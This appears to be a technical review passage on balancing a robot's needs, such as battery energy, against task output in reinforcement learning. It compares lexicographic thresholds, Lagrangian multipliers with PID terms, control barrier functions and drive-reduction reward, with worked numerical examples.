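Tercan and Prabhu found another kind of failure in a small maze. The agent's first objective is to reach a goal, which gives a reward only on arrival, and its second is to avoid bad tiles. With discounting, only the final step into the goal has the full value, so every other action falls short of a threshold set at that value. The agent then heads straight for the goal and ignores the bad tiles. Without discounting, every action has the full value as long as the agent could still reach the goal later, so all these actions tie and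 the agent may wander forever.

A slack helps only if the agent discounts future rewards heavily. If the reward at the goal is 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the slack must be below 0.1, or the agent may turn away when it is one step from the goal. But the slack must be at least 0.171 for the agent to take the four-step route around the bad tiles instead of the two-step route across them. Both conditions can hold only if the discount factor is below about 0.62, and designers normally choose values close to 1.

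A longer maze has four rows of bad tiles, and avoiding each row takes two extra steps. The rows nearest the start and the goal have a penalty of 5 and the two in the middle have a penalty of 4, so a natural policy is to avoid the worst rows and cross the others. Neither a fixed threshold nor a fixed slack can represent this policy. A threshold that allows a detour at the start also allows one at every later row, because values rise as the agent approaches the goal. A slack that allows a detour near the goal also allows one at every earlier row.

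Tercan and Prabhu also tried learning from the action the agent takes next instead of the best available one. The agent's policy then oscillated without settling.

### Strict order without a threshold

The learning problem is much easier when the order is strict. The agent learns value estimates for the need exactly as it would if the need were its only objective. Once those estimates settle, the best actions for the need in each state are fixed, and the agent can learn about output by ordinary Q-learning over those actions.

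Skalse and colleagues prove that a method of this type converges to a lexicographically optimal policy under five conditions. There must be finitely many states and actions, the rewards must be bounded, and either the discount factors must be below 1 or every policy must eventually end the task. The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, with learning rates that shrink at a suitable pace. Its tolerance, the difference in value below which it treats two actions as tied, must be smaller than any real difference between two actions.

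Designers usually can't check the condition on tolerance in advance. Skalse and colleagues prove that even if it fails, the shortfall on each of the two top-ranked objectives eventually stays within the tolerance divided by (1 − discount factor), the same form of bound as for Li and Czarnecki's slack. A tolerance small enough to satisfy the theorem gives the cleanest guarantee but is the most likely to keep the robot on its charger, so a larger one may be useful for a need because it lets the robot work at all.

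Skalse and colleagues compared three lexicographic methods with three constrained learning methods in three simulated tasks, running each method ten times per task. LDQN, their method based on Q-learning, gave the most varied results.

In a cart-pole balancing task with a cost for leaving a safe region, the lexicographic methods and two of the constrained methods learned quite safe policies. Of these, LDQN earned the most reward, about as much as methods that ignored safety.

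In a large grid with unsafe squares, LDQN was the safest method but earned no reward. The agent slipped at random on one step in ten, so almost any trip to the goal risked landing on an unsafe square. LDQN seems to have avoided the goal to stay safe, like the robot that never leaves its charger, though it may simply have failed to learn the route. The other two lexicographic methods, which adjust the policy directly and use self-adjusting weights to enforce the order, were about as safe as two of the constrained methods and earned the most reward.

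In the third task, a car had to cross a busy junction, and every method caused about as many collisions as an agent that acted at random. The lexicographic methods still learned to reach the destination more often. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully, because an agent that can't make progress on its first objective at least improves on its second. This is dangerous when the first objective is a need, because the ranking protects the need only as well as the agent understands how its actions affect it. If a robot hasn't learned how to use its charger, all its actions look equally bad for its energy, so it chooses among them by output alone.

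### Adjusting the policy directly

The trouble with thresholds comes from the tables of values, so Tercan and Prabhu propose a method without them. It adjusts the policy's parameters using the gradient of each objective, which is the direction of change that raises that objective fastest. At each step, the method follows the gradient of the most important objective still below its threshold, after removing any part that would lower a higher-ranked objective. It also keeps a safety margin, because a step of finite size can lower an objective even when the direction is exactly neutral for it.

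In a maze where the top objective was to avoid bad tiles along the way, seven of ten runs found a policy that succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time. In a maze where the top objective was to reach the goal, four of ten runs did. Thresholded Q-learning fails on both kinds of task, so this is progress, but a method used in a warehouse would need to work in more than four runs out of ten.

*LPPG-RL* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) refines the idea. Each update follows the gradient of the lowest-ranked objective as closely as possible without lowering any higher-ranked objective, at least for a very small step. A projection algorithm found this direction in 0.93 milliseconds with three objectives, compared with 18.3 for a general-purpose solver, but the advantage disappears at about 100 objectives.

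They also found that an agent can get stuck if it always works on the whole list of objectives. Their method therefore picks a random cut-off at each update and works only on the objectives above it, so that the agent gets practice on each one.

The main test of LPPG-RL used a small map with an obstacle between the start and the goal. Staying on the map came first, avoiding the obstacle second and reaching the goal third. After a million steps, LPPG-RL scored 0 on avoiding the obstacle, which means it never entered it. Tercan and Prabhu's method scored −19 and Skalse and colleagues' LPPO scored −20. LPPG-RL scored 427 for reaching the goal, compared with 714 and 740 for the other two methods, which had learned to cut through the obstacle. With a second goal added, LPPG-RL avoided the obstacle and reached both goals, whichever goal ranked higher, while neither of the other methods completed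 every objective.

Qiu and colleagues blame the rival methods' failures partly on settings that are hard to tune, so a more careful search might narrow the gap. Their other test used a simulated human body, with staying upright ranked first, moving forward second and saving effort third. Compared with a standard method trained on a weighted sum, LPPG-RL moved forward much better (108 against 62) and used less effort (16 against 27), but scored slightly lower on staying upright (543 against 571). That last difference is within the spread between runs, and Qiu and colleagues attribute it to the time spent practising the other objectives. Still, ranking an objective first doesn't guarantee that the trained agent will outperform other methods on it.

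### Ranked rewards in language models

Developers of language models face a related problem. They often train a model by having it write several responses to a prompt, scoring each one and adjusting the model to favour the highest-scoring ones. The main score might measure whether an answer is correct, and an auxiliary score might reward brevity. Many designs already limit the auxiliary score when the answer is wrong, so that a short wrong answer can't score well.

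*CONCUR* (Leng, Si et al., 2026) shows that this limit isn't enough. GDPO, the training method it builds on, rescales each score within a group of responses to a fixed spread, then adds the rescaled scores. Suppose all eight answers in a group are correct and one has a brevity score 0.01 lower than the rest. Since the answers don't differ in correctness, rescaling magnifies the brevity difference, and that answer's total is −2.47. A wrong answer in a group with four correct and four wrong is penalized less, with a total of −1.87.

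CONCUR changes the auxiliary scores as little as possible so that a response with a higher main score never has a lower auxiliary score. In its default version, all responses with the maximum main score must also have the same auxiliary score. Leng and colleagues trained three models on mathematics, coding, following instructions and writing. Over 15 benchmarks, CONCUR's average was more than four points above GDPO's on every model (64.0 against 58.4 for the model with the largest gain). Dropping the auxiliary scores raised mathematics scores by more than seven points but lowered writing scores by more than four, and the average was lower than CONCUR's.

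The priority order alone raised the writing scores by at least 4.5 points. It had no effect on mathematics, where the limit on wrong answers already enforced that order. Mathematics improved when all correct answers received the same brevity score. This goes beyond lexicographic priority, which would let brevity decide among correct answers. Letting a lower objective break ties is harmless when choosing between finished plans, but in training each tie-break also changes the model, and repeated pressure for brevity seems to have made it worse at mathematics.

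Neither score in these experiments is a need, and both run from 0 to 1, so the results are evidence about ranked rewards in general, not about set points or unlimited output. Leng and colleagues also concede that a strict order is the wrong choice when a designer wants a large gain in the auxiliary score to outweigh a small difference in the main score.

### Hard thresholds or soft ones?

The main case against strict order rests on that concession. With its threshold at 0.8, the packing robot will run its energy down from 1 to 0.8 to pack a single box, but won't spend another 0.001 to pack a million boxes. Few owners value energy that way. The soft constraints that Pihlakas prefers avoid this jump. Smith and colleagues add that designers may not know the right threshold in advance, and that strict rankings could become too inflexible with dozens of objectives. In their tests, SFELLA learned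 faster than a thresholded method on three of four tasks and reached the same final performance.

A fixed ranking of several needs has a similar fault. If energy ranks above motor temperature, a robot with energy at n = 0.79, just below the threshold, will go to the charger even if its motor is about to burn out. Qiu and colleagues name the fixed order as a limitation of their method. With a soft-minimum, the robot would deal with the motor first, since that need is in worse condition.

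The sudden switch also protects the need. Unless the value of output is capped, a large enough gain in output can still outweigh a soft constraint. A threshold on energy stays where the designer put it when the output doubles or the owner starts counting output in items. It is also easier to state and check. A technician can read the battery level and see whether it is above 0.8, but can't easily see whether an exponent is steep enough.

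Designers can also soften the switch by ranking several thresholds. For example, the robot's priorities could be to keep energy above 0.3, then keep the motor below its danger point, then pack 100 boxes, then bring energy above 0.8, then pack more boxes. The robot would let its battery fall toward 0.3 to finish the first 100 boxes, but it would recharge to 0.8 before packing more. It would also deal with an overheating motor before a slightly low battery. Because packing beyond 100 boxes ranks last, no amount of it could outweigh either energy threshold.

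Each extra threshold adds a number to choose and an objective to learn. When Tercan and Prabhu tested thresholded Q-learning on a task with six objectives, it failed to find the right policy, although it had solved the same type of task with fewer objectives. Their own method succeeded, but only with the right safety margin.

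## Can the weight on a need adjust itself?

The weight on a need can adjust itself if the designer sets a limit on neglect instead of setting the weight directly. A simple rule then raises the weight while the agent exceeds the limit and lowers it while the agent is below it. Unlike a fixed weight, this weight adjusts in proportion to the rewards on offer, but the agent may neglect the need badly while the weight catches up. A limit on average neglect also permits short spells of severe neglect, so some engineers who build robots to run for months use a limit that applies at every moment.

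### A limit instead of a weight

Researchers usually describe this kind of task as a constrained Markov decision process, a reinforcement learning task with one or more added costs, each with a limit. The agent looks for the policy that earns the most reward while keeping each expected total cost within its limit. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) gives wear on a robot's parts as an example of a cost worth limiting.

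For the packing robot, let the cost of a day be the squared deviation (n − 1)², with no weight in front, and limit its average to 0.04. A robot that ends every day at n = 0.8 just meets the limit. If X is the average output per day and L is the average squared deviation, the problem is to

maximise X, subject to L ≤ 0.04

The multiplier method turns this back into a single score:

S = X − λ × (L − 0.04)

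The multiplier λ does the job of w in the running example, but the designer doesn't choose it. Instead, we can think of an opponent choosing λ to make the robot's score as low as possible. If L is above 0.04, the opponent can lower the score indefinitely by raising λ. If L is below 0.04, any positive λ would raise the score, so the opponent sets λ to zero and the score is simply X. The policy that does best against this opponent therefore produces the most output of any policy that meets the limit, as the designer wanted.

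The opponent can also work in small steps. Raising λ slightly changes the score by −(L − 0.04) times the increase, so the opponent should raise λ when the robot is over its limit and lower it when the robot is under. This gives the update rule

new λ = λ + K × (L − 0.04), or 0 if the result is negative

where K is a positive step size. The floor at zero is there because a negative multiplier would reward the robot for straying from its set point.

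### Four updates by hand

Suppose the robot gains 8 extra boxes for each unit of energy it spends and doesn't replace. Each day it chooses the energy shortfall d that maximises 8d − λd², which is d = 4/λ. Each evening a program updates λ with K = 50. The table starts from λ = 10, the weight used in earlier examples.

| Day | Multiplier | Final energy | Squared deviation | Change in multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
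| 1 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.160 | +6.0 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.75 | 0.063 | +1.1 |
| 3 | 17.1 | 0.77 | 0.055 | +0.7 |
| 4 | 17.9 | 0.78 | 0.050 | +0.5 |

The energy reaches 0.79 after about a week, then slowly approaches 0.8 as the multiplier rises towards 20. The Lagrange multiplier for the limit is 20, a value that the designer of a fixed penalty would have had to know in advance.

The multiplier also falls when it isn't needed. If the robot moves to a site beside its charger, where its squared deviation stays at 0.01, λ drops by 1.5 a day and reaches zero after two weeks.

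### Multiplying the reward by 1,000

Now suppose the owner starts counting each box as 1,000 points. The new score is

1,000X − λ × (L − 0.04) = 1,000 × [X − (λ/1,000) × (L − 0.04)]

The outer factor of 1,000 doesn't affect which policy is best, so λ = 20,000 now produces the same behaviour that λ = 20 did before. The update rule moves λ towards 20,000 because the robot is over its limit until λ gets there, and the energy ends at 0.8 again. With a fixed weight of 20, which happened to be right under the old units, the robot would drain its battery completely.

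But the multiplier takes far longer to reach 20,000. With λ starting at 10 and K still at 50, it can rise by at most 48 per day, even when the battery is empty. The robot ends each of the first 84 days with an empty battery and takes more than eight years to return to the 0.75 it previously reached on day 2. The designer would have to multiply both K and the starting value of λ by 1,000 to reproduce the table. So the reward's units don't affect the final behaviour, but they still affect the learning.

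Stooke and colleagues propose a fix for this. Each time the program adjusts the policy, it measures how strongly the reward and the cost each pull on the policy's parameters, then rescales the cost's pull to match the reward's. They multiplied the rewards in simulated robot tasks by 10 and by 0.1. Without the fix, the agents learned at very different speeds. With it, learning was nearly identical across the hundredfold range. But when the cost barely pulls on the policy, the fix could magnify a trivial difference in cost, much as rescaling magnified trivial differences in brevity in the language models that Leng and colleagues trained.

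### Lag and oscillation

The multiplier rises only after the agent has broken the limit. Stooke and colleagues point out that the method's convergence proofs assume a multiplier that changes more slowly than the policy, so the agent may go through many bad policies before the penalty takes full effect. The robot in the table finds the best response to each new multiplier within a day, but a real learner may need millions of steps.

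Lag can also return after training if the rewards change. If boxes become ten times as valuable overnight, a robot that has settled at λ = 20 empties its battery on the first day and needs about a month to get back to 0.75. That assumes the program is still updating λ and the robot is still learning. If the designer freezes both when training ends, λ becomes a fixed weight that a large enough reward can outweigh.

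The same rule can also cause the opposite error. If λ starts at zero, the robot drains its battery on day 1, λ jumps to 48, and the robot then does little work. Since λ can fall by at most 2 a day (50 × 0.04), it takes about four weeks to come down to 21.

With a slow learner, the penalty can alternate between too strong and too weak. The multiplier rises while the loss is above its limit, so it peaks just as the loss comes back to the limit. The penalty is then stronger than necessary, and the loss keeps falling. The multiplier declines until the loss climbs back to the limit, by which time the penalty is too weak. The loss and the multiplier therefore oscillate a quarter of a cycle out of step, a pattern Stooke and colleagues saw in a simulated four-legged robot that had to avoid hazards.

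They recognised the update rule as integral control, which engineers use to steer a system by the accumulated error. Engineers usually add two more terms to it, and Stooke and colleagues did the same:

λ = K_P × (current excess) + K_I × (accumulated excess) + K_D × (latest rise in the loss)

The excess is the loss minus its limit, and the result again cannot fall below zero. The K_P term reacts at once. With K_P = 50, the robot's excess of 0.12 on day 1 adds 6 to the multiplier that evening, and that part disappears as soon as the robot is back at its limit. The K_D term reacts to a rising loss before any breach. If the loss rises from 0.01 to 0.03, both under the limit, a K_D of 50 adds 1 to the multiplier. The accumulated term is still needed, because without it a small breach could persist forever.

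In one task, the four-legged robot's costs swung up and down with the usual rule (K_I = 0.01). Adding the first term, with K_P = 1, damped the swings at all four cost limits that Stooke and colleagues tried, from 50 to 200 per episode of 1,000 steps. Raising K_I to 0.1 also removed the swings, but the weight jumped between extremes and the robot earned less reward. In a second task, the extra term reduced most swings to the level of random noise for any K_I above 0.0001, and the reward stayed fairly high for any K_I below 0.1, so a designer could choose K_I from a thousandfold range. In a separate test, the K_D term removed the initial overshoot.

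Although these simulations limit contact with hazards rather than regulate a need with a set point, the multiplier is calculated the same way. The extra terms make breaches of the limit smaller and shorter, but they don't guarantee that none will happen during learning.

### A limit the agent cannot meet

Suppose the charger develops a fault and the robot can end each day at 0.6 at best. Its excess is then 0.12 every day, and λ keeps rising by 6 a day, from 20 to about 2,200 after a year. This is reasonable while the charger is broken, because a robot that can't meet its need should concentrate on it. But once someone repairs the charger, λ falls by only 2 a day, so the robot needs about three years to return to normal, and at first it packs less than 1 per cent of the extra boxes it could. Control engineers call this integral windup.

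Capping the multiplier λ at 100 would shorten the recovery to about eight weeks. But the cap is effectively a fixed weight, and a robot that could gain 200 boxes per unit of energy would still drain its battery.

Large multipliers also disrupt learning by making each change to the policy too big. Stooke and colleagues therefore divide the whole score by 1 + λ. This keeps the changes a steady size without affecting which policy is best, but it doesn't shorten the windup.

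A designer may not know in advance which limits the agent can meet, so one of the lexicographic methods that Skalse and colleagues tested uses multipliers but sets the limits itself. The agent first learns to do as well as it can on the top objective. The level it reaches, minus a small tolerance, becomes the limit while it works on the next objective. The tolerance is necessary because the theory behind multipliers requires that some policy meet the limit with room to spare. If the charger later fails, the limit will be too high until the agent learns a new one.

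### What an average allows

Like a lexicographic threshold on an average, the limit of 0.04 allows the battery to be empty 4 per cent of the time, or about two weeks a year, if the robot stays at its set point the rest of the time.

Under steady rewards the robot has no reason to do this, because a squared loss penalises a few big shortfalls more than many small ones. Uneven rewards can give it a reason. Suppose that for a fortnight each year, every extra box is worth 100 times as much as usual. The best policy that meets the limit is to end every day of that fortnight empty and stay at about 0.96 for the rest of the year. The multiplier doesn't correct this, because the robot is within its allowance. A heating system with a limit of the same form could leave a hospital ward unheated for two weeks each winter.

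A tighter limit helps, but it also rules out acceptable levels. To prevent even one empty day a year, the designer would have to keep the average below 1/365, about 0.0027. A robot with steady rewards would then have to stay above 0.94 every day, although 0.8 would be acceptable.

### Limits that hold at every moment

A direct solution is to require that the energy never falls below 0.8 at all. Control engineers have a tool for this, the control barrier function, which Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, survey. The designer picks a function h of the system's state that is zero or more exactly when the system is safe. For a floor at 0.8, h is n − 0.8. The controller may then take any action for which

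rate of change of h ≥ −a × h

where a is a positive constant. With a = 0.5 per hour, a robot at n = 1 may lose up to 0.1 of its energy per hour. At 0.9 it may lose up to 0.05, and at 0.8 it may lose nothing. The permitted drain shrinks as the floor gets closer, so a robot that starts above the floor never crosses it. If an accident leaves the robot at 0.7, the rule requires it to gain at least 0.05 an hour, which brings it back.

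A designer can apply this rule to any existing controller by adding a small program called a safety filter. At each moment, the filter takes the action that the controller proposes and finds the closest action that satisfies the rule. Ames and colleagues describe a safety filter on a Segway-type robot, where it took 0.4 milliseconds to run. After a kick, the robot stayed upright with the filter and fell over without it.

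For the packing robot, the controller that proposes actions could be a policy trained only to maximise the number of boxes packed. The filter would leave those actions unchanged while the battery was well charged and override them when the charge neared its floor. Like a strict ranking, the filter sets no exchange rate between boxes and energy, so there is no weight to adjust and no lag.

A floor on energy is not quite enough, because a robot at 0.81 that is far from its charger can no longer obey the rule. Ames and colleagues therefore subtract the energy needed for the trip:

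h = energy − minimum energy − energy needed to reach the charger

If every 100 metres uses 0.02, a robot working 500 metres from its charger has to turn back when its energy falls to 0.9. A second barrier, maximum energy − energy, prevents overcharging, and the smaller of the two barriers must stay at zero or above. With a maximum of 1.2, this keeps the robot's energy between 0.8 and 1.2, the comfortable range around a set point.

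### Robot ecology

Magnus Egerstedt, a roboticist at the University of California, Irvine, and his colleagues have built an approach to robots on this idea. In the abstract of his talk *Constraint-Based Control Design for Long Duration Autonomy*, Egerstedt writes that for robots deployed over long periods, optimality should "take a backseat to 'survivability'". The 2018 paper *Robot ecology* borrows from the study of how organisms depend on their surroundings and expresses a robot's survival requirements as a combination of barrier functions.

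Notomista and Egerstedt (2018), in *Constraint-Driven Coordinated Control of Multi-Robot Systems*, object to the usual practice of weighing a robot's task against its energy reserve. They say it takes careful tuning to stop robots from trading survival for shorter-term rewards, which is the problem of outweighing. Each of their robots minimises its effort subject to constraints, one of which is doing its task, and has no performance score to maximise. The task constraint includes a slack variable that lets the robot fall short of it with a penalty. The energy and collision constraints have no slack, so the robot gives up some of its task when they conflict with it.

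In a test of this, six small wheeled robots had to spread out over an area, avoid two moving obstacles and keep their simulated batteries above a minimum. Each robot went through two charging cycles, and its energy never fell below the minimum.

Notomista and Egerstedt (2019), in *Persistification of Robotic Tasks*, repeated the exercise with a safety filter and real batteries. Seven robots covered a test area of 4.5 by 3.5 metres with wireless charging stations along one edge. All seven kept their charge between the minimum and maximum, but the team covered the area less well than it would have with unlimited energy.

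A robot that only has to stay above a minimum charge will leave the charger as soon as it has gained a little, and then has to come back soon. Notomista and Egerstedt's 2019 design also addresses this problem, by adding a softer requirement that a robot that has started charging should continue until it is full. In a simulated exploration task, the robot with this rule made fewer visits to the charger and strayed less from its task overall.

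Notomista's 2023 lecture slides, *Design of robotic swarms for long-term environmental monitoring*, defend the approach by arguing that there is no right way to combine objectives, which a designer could add or multiply, but exactly one way to combine constraints, which is to enforce them all. That is possible only when some action satisfies every constraint. When none does, the designer has to decide which constraint gives way, and using the slack variable in the 2018 design in effect ranks survival above the task. The slides list feasibility and robustness as open questions.

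The guarantee also depends on a correct model of how the robot gains and loses energy. Notomista and Egerstedt (2019) protect against errors by assuming that the battery always drains at its fastest rate, so the real robot usually has more charge than the model predicts. This margin can't protect against breakdowns. In a simulation in *Resilience and Energy-Awareness in Constraint-Driven-Controlled Multi-Robot Systems* (2022), one of six robots failed away from its charging station and couldn't return. Its energy fell below the minimum, while the other five stayed above it.

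Engineers are still building on these ideas. In *Energy-Constrained Resilient Multi-Robot Coverage Control* (2025), robots switch between covering an area and returning to base, under rules that ensure no battery runs out. In *Adaptive Ergodic Search with Energy-Aware Scheduling for Persistent Multi-Robot Missions* (2025), drones share one moving charger, so each needs enough energy to reach it and their returns must be spaced far enough apart. The paper proves that both conditions still hold for the remaining drones after some fail, if the team detects the failures and leaves the failed drones out of the schedule. Its experiments assume that recharging takes no time, which makes the spacing easier than it would be in the field.

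A robot can also keep the limit from binding by needing less energy. SlothBot, a slow solar-powered robot that hangs from a cable, alternates between monitoring its surroundings and sleeping, and shuts down when its battery is low. In *‘SlothBot in the Garden’ Demonstrates Hyper-Efficient Conservation Robot*, Georgia Tech announced a test of several months in the Atlanta Botanical Garden. In *RaccoonBot*, Mendez-Flores, Pourshahidi and Egerstedt (2025) describe a successor that moves along its wire to find direct sunlight, and report that it harvests enough energy to power itself.

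All of these designs rely on a formula that links the robot's actions to its energy. That formula is easy to write for a battery, because engineers can measure how fast it drains and how far away the charger is. Stooke and colleagues note that designers can't always write a limit directly in terms of actions or states, in which case the agent has to learn to avoid the harm. For needs like this, such as limiting wear on a gripper when nobody knows which movements cause it, the designer may have to accept an average limit and a multiplier that lags.

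## Does it matter how needs and performance are added up over time?

It matters because the same transform can protect a need when the agent applies it to a total but fail to protect it when applied at every step. Suppose the packing robot packs ten boxes a step for 100 steps. If its score is the sum, over all steps, of the logarithm of one plus the boxes packed in that step, each step adds ln 11, about 2.4, and the whole job scores about 240. If its score is the logarithm of one plus the total number of boxes, the job scores ln 1,001, about 6.9.

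A per-step logarithm therefore gives no diminishing returns over time. The last ten boxes add 2.4, the same as the first ten, whereas under the logarithm of the total they add only 0.01. A per-step logarithm does discourage bursts of work. A hundred boxes packed in one step are worth 4.6, while the same hundred spread evenly over ten steps are worth 24.

If performance is scored by the logarithm of the total number of boxes packed, a robot never accepts a single penalty of 10 just to pack twice as fast, as shown earlier. With a logarithm taken at each step and then summed, packing 20 boxes a step instead of 10 gains 0.65 at every step, so neglecting the need gives a higher score from the 16th step on.

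Needs usually work the other way round, with the loss applied at each point in time before averaging. Suppose the robot's energy alternates daily between 0 and 2. Its average is 1, which is the target, so a squared loss applied to the average is zero. Applied daily, the same loss is always 10, because the robot is always either empty or dangerously overcharged.

If the objective takes the logarithm of total output but subtracts the need loss at every step, the total loss grows faster than the reward for output. A robot that works at n = 0.9 loses 0.1 per step. After 100 steps it has lost 10 and gained 6.9 for its thousand boxes, so it would have scored higher by staying on the charger. Over a long job, this combination protects the need but leads the robot to stop working.

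### Three places to apply a transform

A utility function turns the results on several objectives into one number. The weighted sum, MORE and SFELLA are all examples. Write u for the utility function, R₁ for the list of rewards at the first step (one for each objective), R₂ for the list at the second step, and E for the average over everything that might happen. A designer can apply u in three places:

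- **Utility of the expected total:** u(E[R₁ + R₂ + …])
- **Expected utility of the total:** E[u(R₁ + R₂ + …)]
- **Sum of per-step utilities:** E[u(R₁) + u(R₂) + …]

If u is a plain weighted sum, all three give the same answer, but otherwise they can favour different policies. The table applies the squared need loss, with w = 10, to three ways a robot might spend ten days. It averages energy and daily loss over the ten days instead of summing them.

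| Energy over ten days | Loss of the expected average | Expected loss of the average | Average daily loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternates between 0 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| A coin toss decides: always 0 or always 2 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Only the daily loss identifies the robot in good condition. The loss of the expected average is the same for that robot as for one that is certain to be in the worst possible condition for all ten days.

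The right choice depends on when the harm or benefit happens. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, recommend the utility of the expected total when the user cares about the average over many runs of a task, and the expected utility of the total when the result of each run matters. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, give an example of each. A company that processes large numbers of videos a day cares about its average power use and delay. A patient goes through a treatment once, so the average over other patients matters little to them. Their example for per-step utilities is a car that hits things. The risk of injury rises steeply with the force of an impact, and many light bumps don't add up to the harm of one violent crash.

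MORE and SFELLA come closest to the utility of the expected total, because the agent applies the transform to its estimate of each objective's total. They are therefore poorly suited to a need whose surpluses and deficits can cancel. The designer can avoid this problem by making the need's reward at each step the negative of its squared deviation, which can't cancel across steps because it is never positive. The running example already does this by squaring the deviation first.

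### Toxic work on three timescales

Mertens and colleagues argue that one problem may need several placements at once. In their example, a company has three workers and three tasks that involve a toxic substance. Each worker does one task a day for 30 days. A worker's daily dose is the task's toxicity times (1 − the worker's skill), plus some random variation. Without the random variation, the daily doses are as follows.

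| Worker | Task 1 (toxicity 70) | Task 2 (toxicity 25) | Task 3 (toxicity 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 (skill 0.75) | 17.5 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| Worker 2 (skill 0.6) | 28 | 10 | 4 |
| Worker 3 (skill 0.2) | 56 | 20 | 8 |

A large dose in one day does immediate damage, and small doses do damage as they build up. Mertens and colleagues model both effects with S-shaped curves, which score a worker close to 1 when the dose is well under a limit and close to 0 when it is well over. The daily limit is 25 and the monthly limit is 400.

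They then trained an agent to draw up the schedule under each placement. With per-step utilities, the agent mostly kept each worker on the task that suited their skill. This respected the daily limit, but worker 1 took in 525 over the month. With the expected utility of the monthly total, the agent rotated the tasks so that everyone ended near 400, but some workers exceeded the daily limit. With the utility of the expected total, it rotated workers 1 and 2 and sacrificed worker 3. Mertens and colleagues also searched for a schedule that did well on the product of the three utilities, and it put worker 3 on the most toxic task even more often.

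They conclude that the company needs more workers or better protection, and that an employer who checks only one timescale might not notice. The arithmetic supports this. Only worker 1 can do task 1 within the daily limit, and doing it for 30 days exceeds the monthly limit, so no schedule meets both limits.

The schedules are weaker evidence about the placements. On the monthly curve, the most even split gives each worker about 406 and scores 1.41 out of 3. Putting worker 3 on task 1 every day scores 1.98, because the curve is flat far above the limit and the extra doses to worker 3 barely lower the score. One person's bounded loss is again outweighed by gains for the other two. But random variation over a month is small, so sacrificing worker 3 should also score better under the expected utility of the total, and the agent didn't find that schedule there. On the product of the three utilities,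 leaving everyone on their suited task scores about 11 and the full sacrifice about 8, so that search seems to have missed a better schedule too. Mertens and colleagues ran each method only three times and describe the experiment as an illustration.

Their general point doesn't depend on the training. In radiation therapy, each session has to spare the surrounding organs, and the doses together have to kill the tumour. A robot's battery also matters on two timescales, since an empty battery stops work at once and deep discharges may wear it out over months. Designers can enforce both a limit at every moment and a limit on an average, as they do in the robots that use barrier functions, but Mertens and colleagues know of no standard learning method that optimises utilities on several timescales together.

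### What drive-reduction reward adds up to

Drive-reduction reward, the fall in drive from one step to the next, looks like a per-step charge for neglect. It adds up to something much smaller. Let D₀ be the drive at the start, D₁ the drive after one step, and so on. Without discounting, the rewards over T steps are

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_T−1 − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

When the rewards are summed, every drive value between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. This is called telescoping. Keramati and Gutkin compare it to a hill walk that rewards each step down and penalises each step up, where the total depends only on the heights of the two ends. A robot could leave its battery empty for a month and recharge on the last day without lowering its score. Although the designer wrote a reward for each step, the score in effect applies the drive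 function to the total change in energy.

With a discount factor γ, the cancellation is not quite complete:

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ) × (D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The sum in the last bracket is the discounted drive, which is the total penalty the robot would receive if its full drive were subtracted from its reward at every step. Drive-reduction reward subtracts only a fraction 1 − γ of that total, or one hundredth when γ = 0.99.

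Suppose the robot starts at its set point, lets its drive rise to 1 on the first step and keeps it there for the rest of a 100-step run. Under drive-reduction reward, it loses 1 on the first step and nothing afterwards, because its drive no longer changes. If its drive were subtracted from its reward at every step, it would lose 100 in total. If neglecting its needs also added 0.1 of output per step, it would gain 10, which is more than the loss of 1 but less than the loss of 100.

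The gap widens as the agent looks further ahead.

| Discount factor | Value of 0.1 extra output a step | Loss from permanent neglect, drive-reduction reward | Loss from permanent neglect, drive charged every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 100 | 1 | 1,000 |

Under drive-reduction reward, a more patient agent has more reason to neglect its needs, because a higher discount factor raises the value of the extra output but leaves the loss from neglect at 1. A designer can correct this by multiplying the drive-reduction reward by 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99, but must change the multiplier whenever the discount factor γ changes.

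This is consistent with Keramati and Gutkin's theorem linking drive-reduction reward to stability, whose proof uses the same identity. For an agent that has only needs, D₀ is fixed, and multiplying everything else by 0.01 doesn't change which policy is best. The factor matters once a designer adds output to the sum.

Metoyer proves the corresponding ceiling for episodes of any length. An agent's total drive-reduction reward can never exceed its starting drive. Metoyer's agents had three needs, each starting 0.5 from its ideal level, so the ceiling was 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. Their drive couldn't rise above 3, so the same identity limits their total loss to 2.25. Both limits are the same for an episode of 600 steps as for one of 10.

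A small change to the formula removes the need's influence altogether. If a programmer writes the reward as D₀ − γD₁ at the first step, D₁ − γD₂ at the second, and so on, the later drive terms cancel completely, and in a task without end every policy collects exactly D₀ from this reward. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the general theorem, which Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999, that adding a reward of this form never changes which policies are best. Designers use this property to give a learner hints without altering its task, but here it means that the robot's best policy ignores the battery except as a means to more boxes. Ordinary drive-reduction reward equals this reward minus a penalty of (1 − γ) times the new drive, and only that small penalty protects the need.

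The same small factor appears when time is continuous. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021) shows that the value of a policy equals the current drive plus ln γ times the discounted drive, and ln γ is about −0.01 when γ is 0.99. The paper's simulated agent, whose body uses up its resources even when it does nothing, learns to predict the discounted drive directly and acts to keep it low. If a designer added output to the discounted drive instead of to the reward, the full penalty of 100 would apply.

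Penalizing drive at every step also has a drawback, since a robot stuck at drive 1 has the same incentive to break down early as one that loses points for running late. Drive-reduction reward doesn't create this incentive, because the stuck robot's drive no longer changes.

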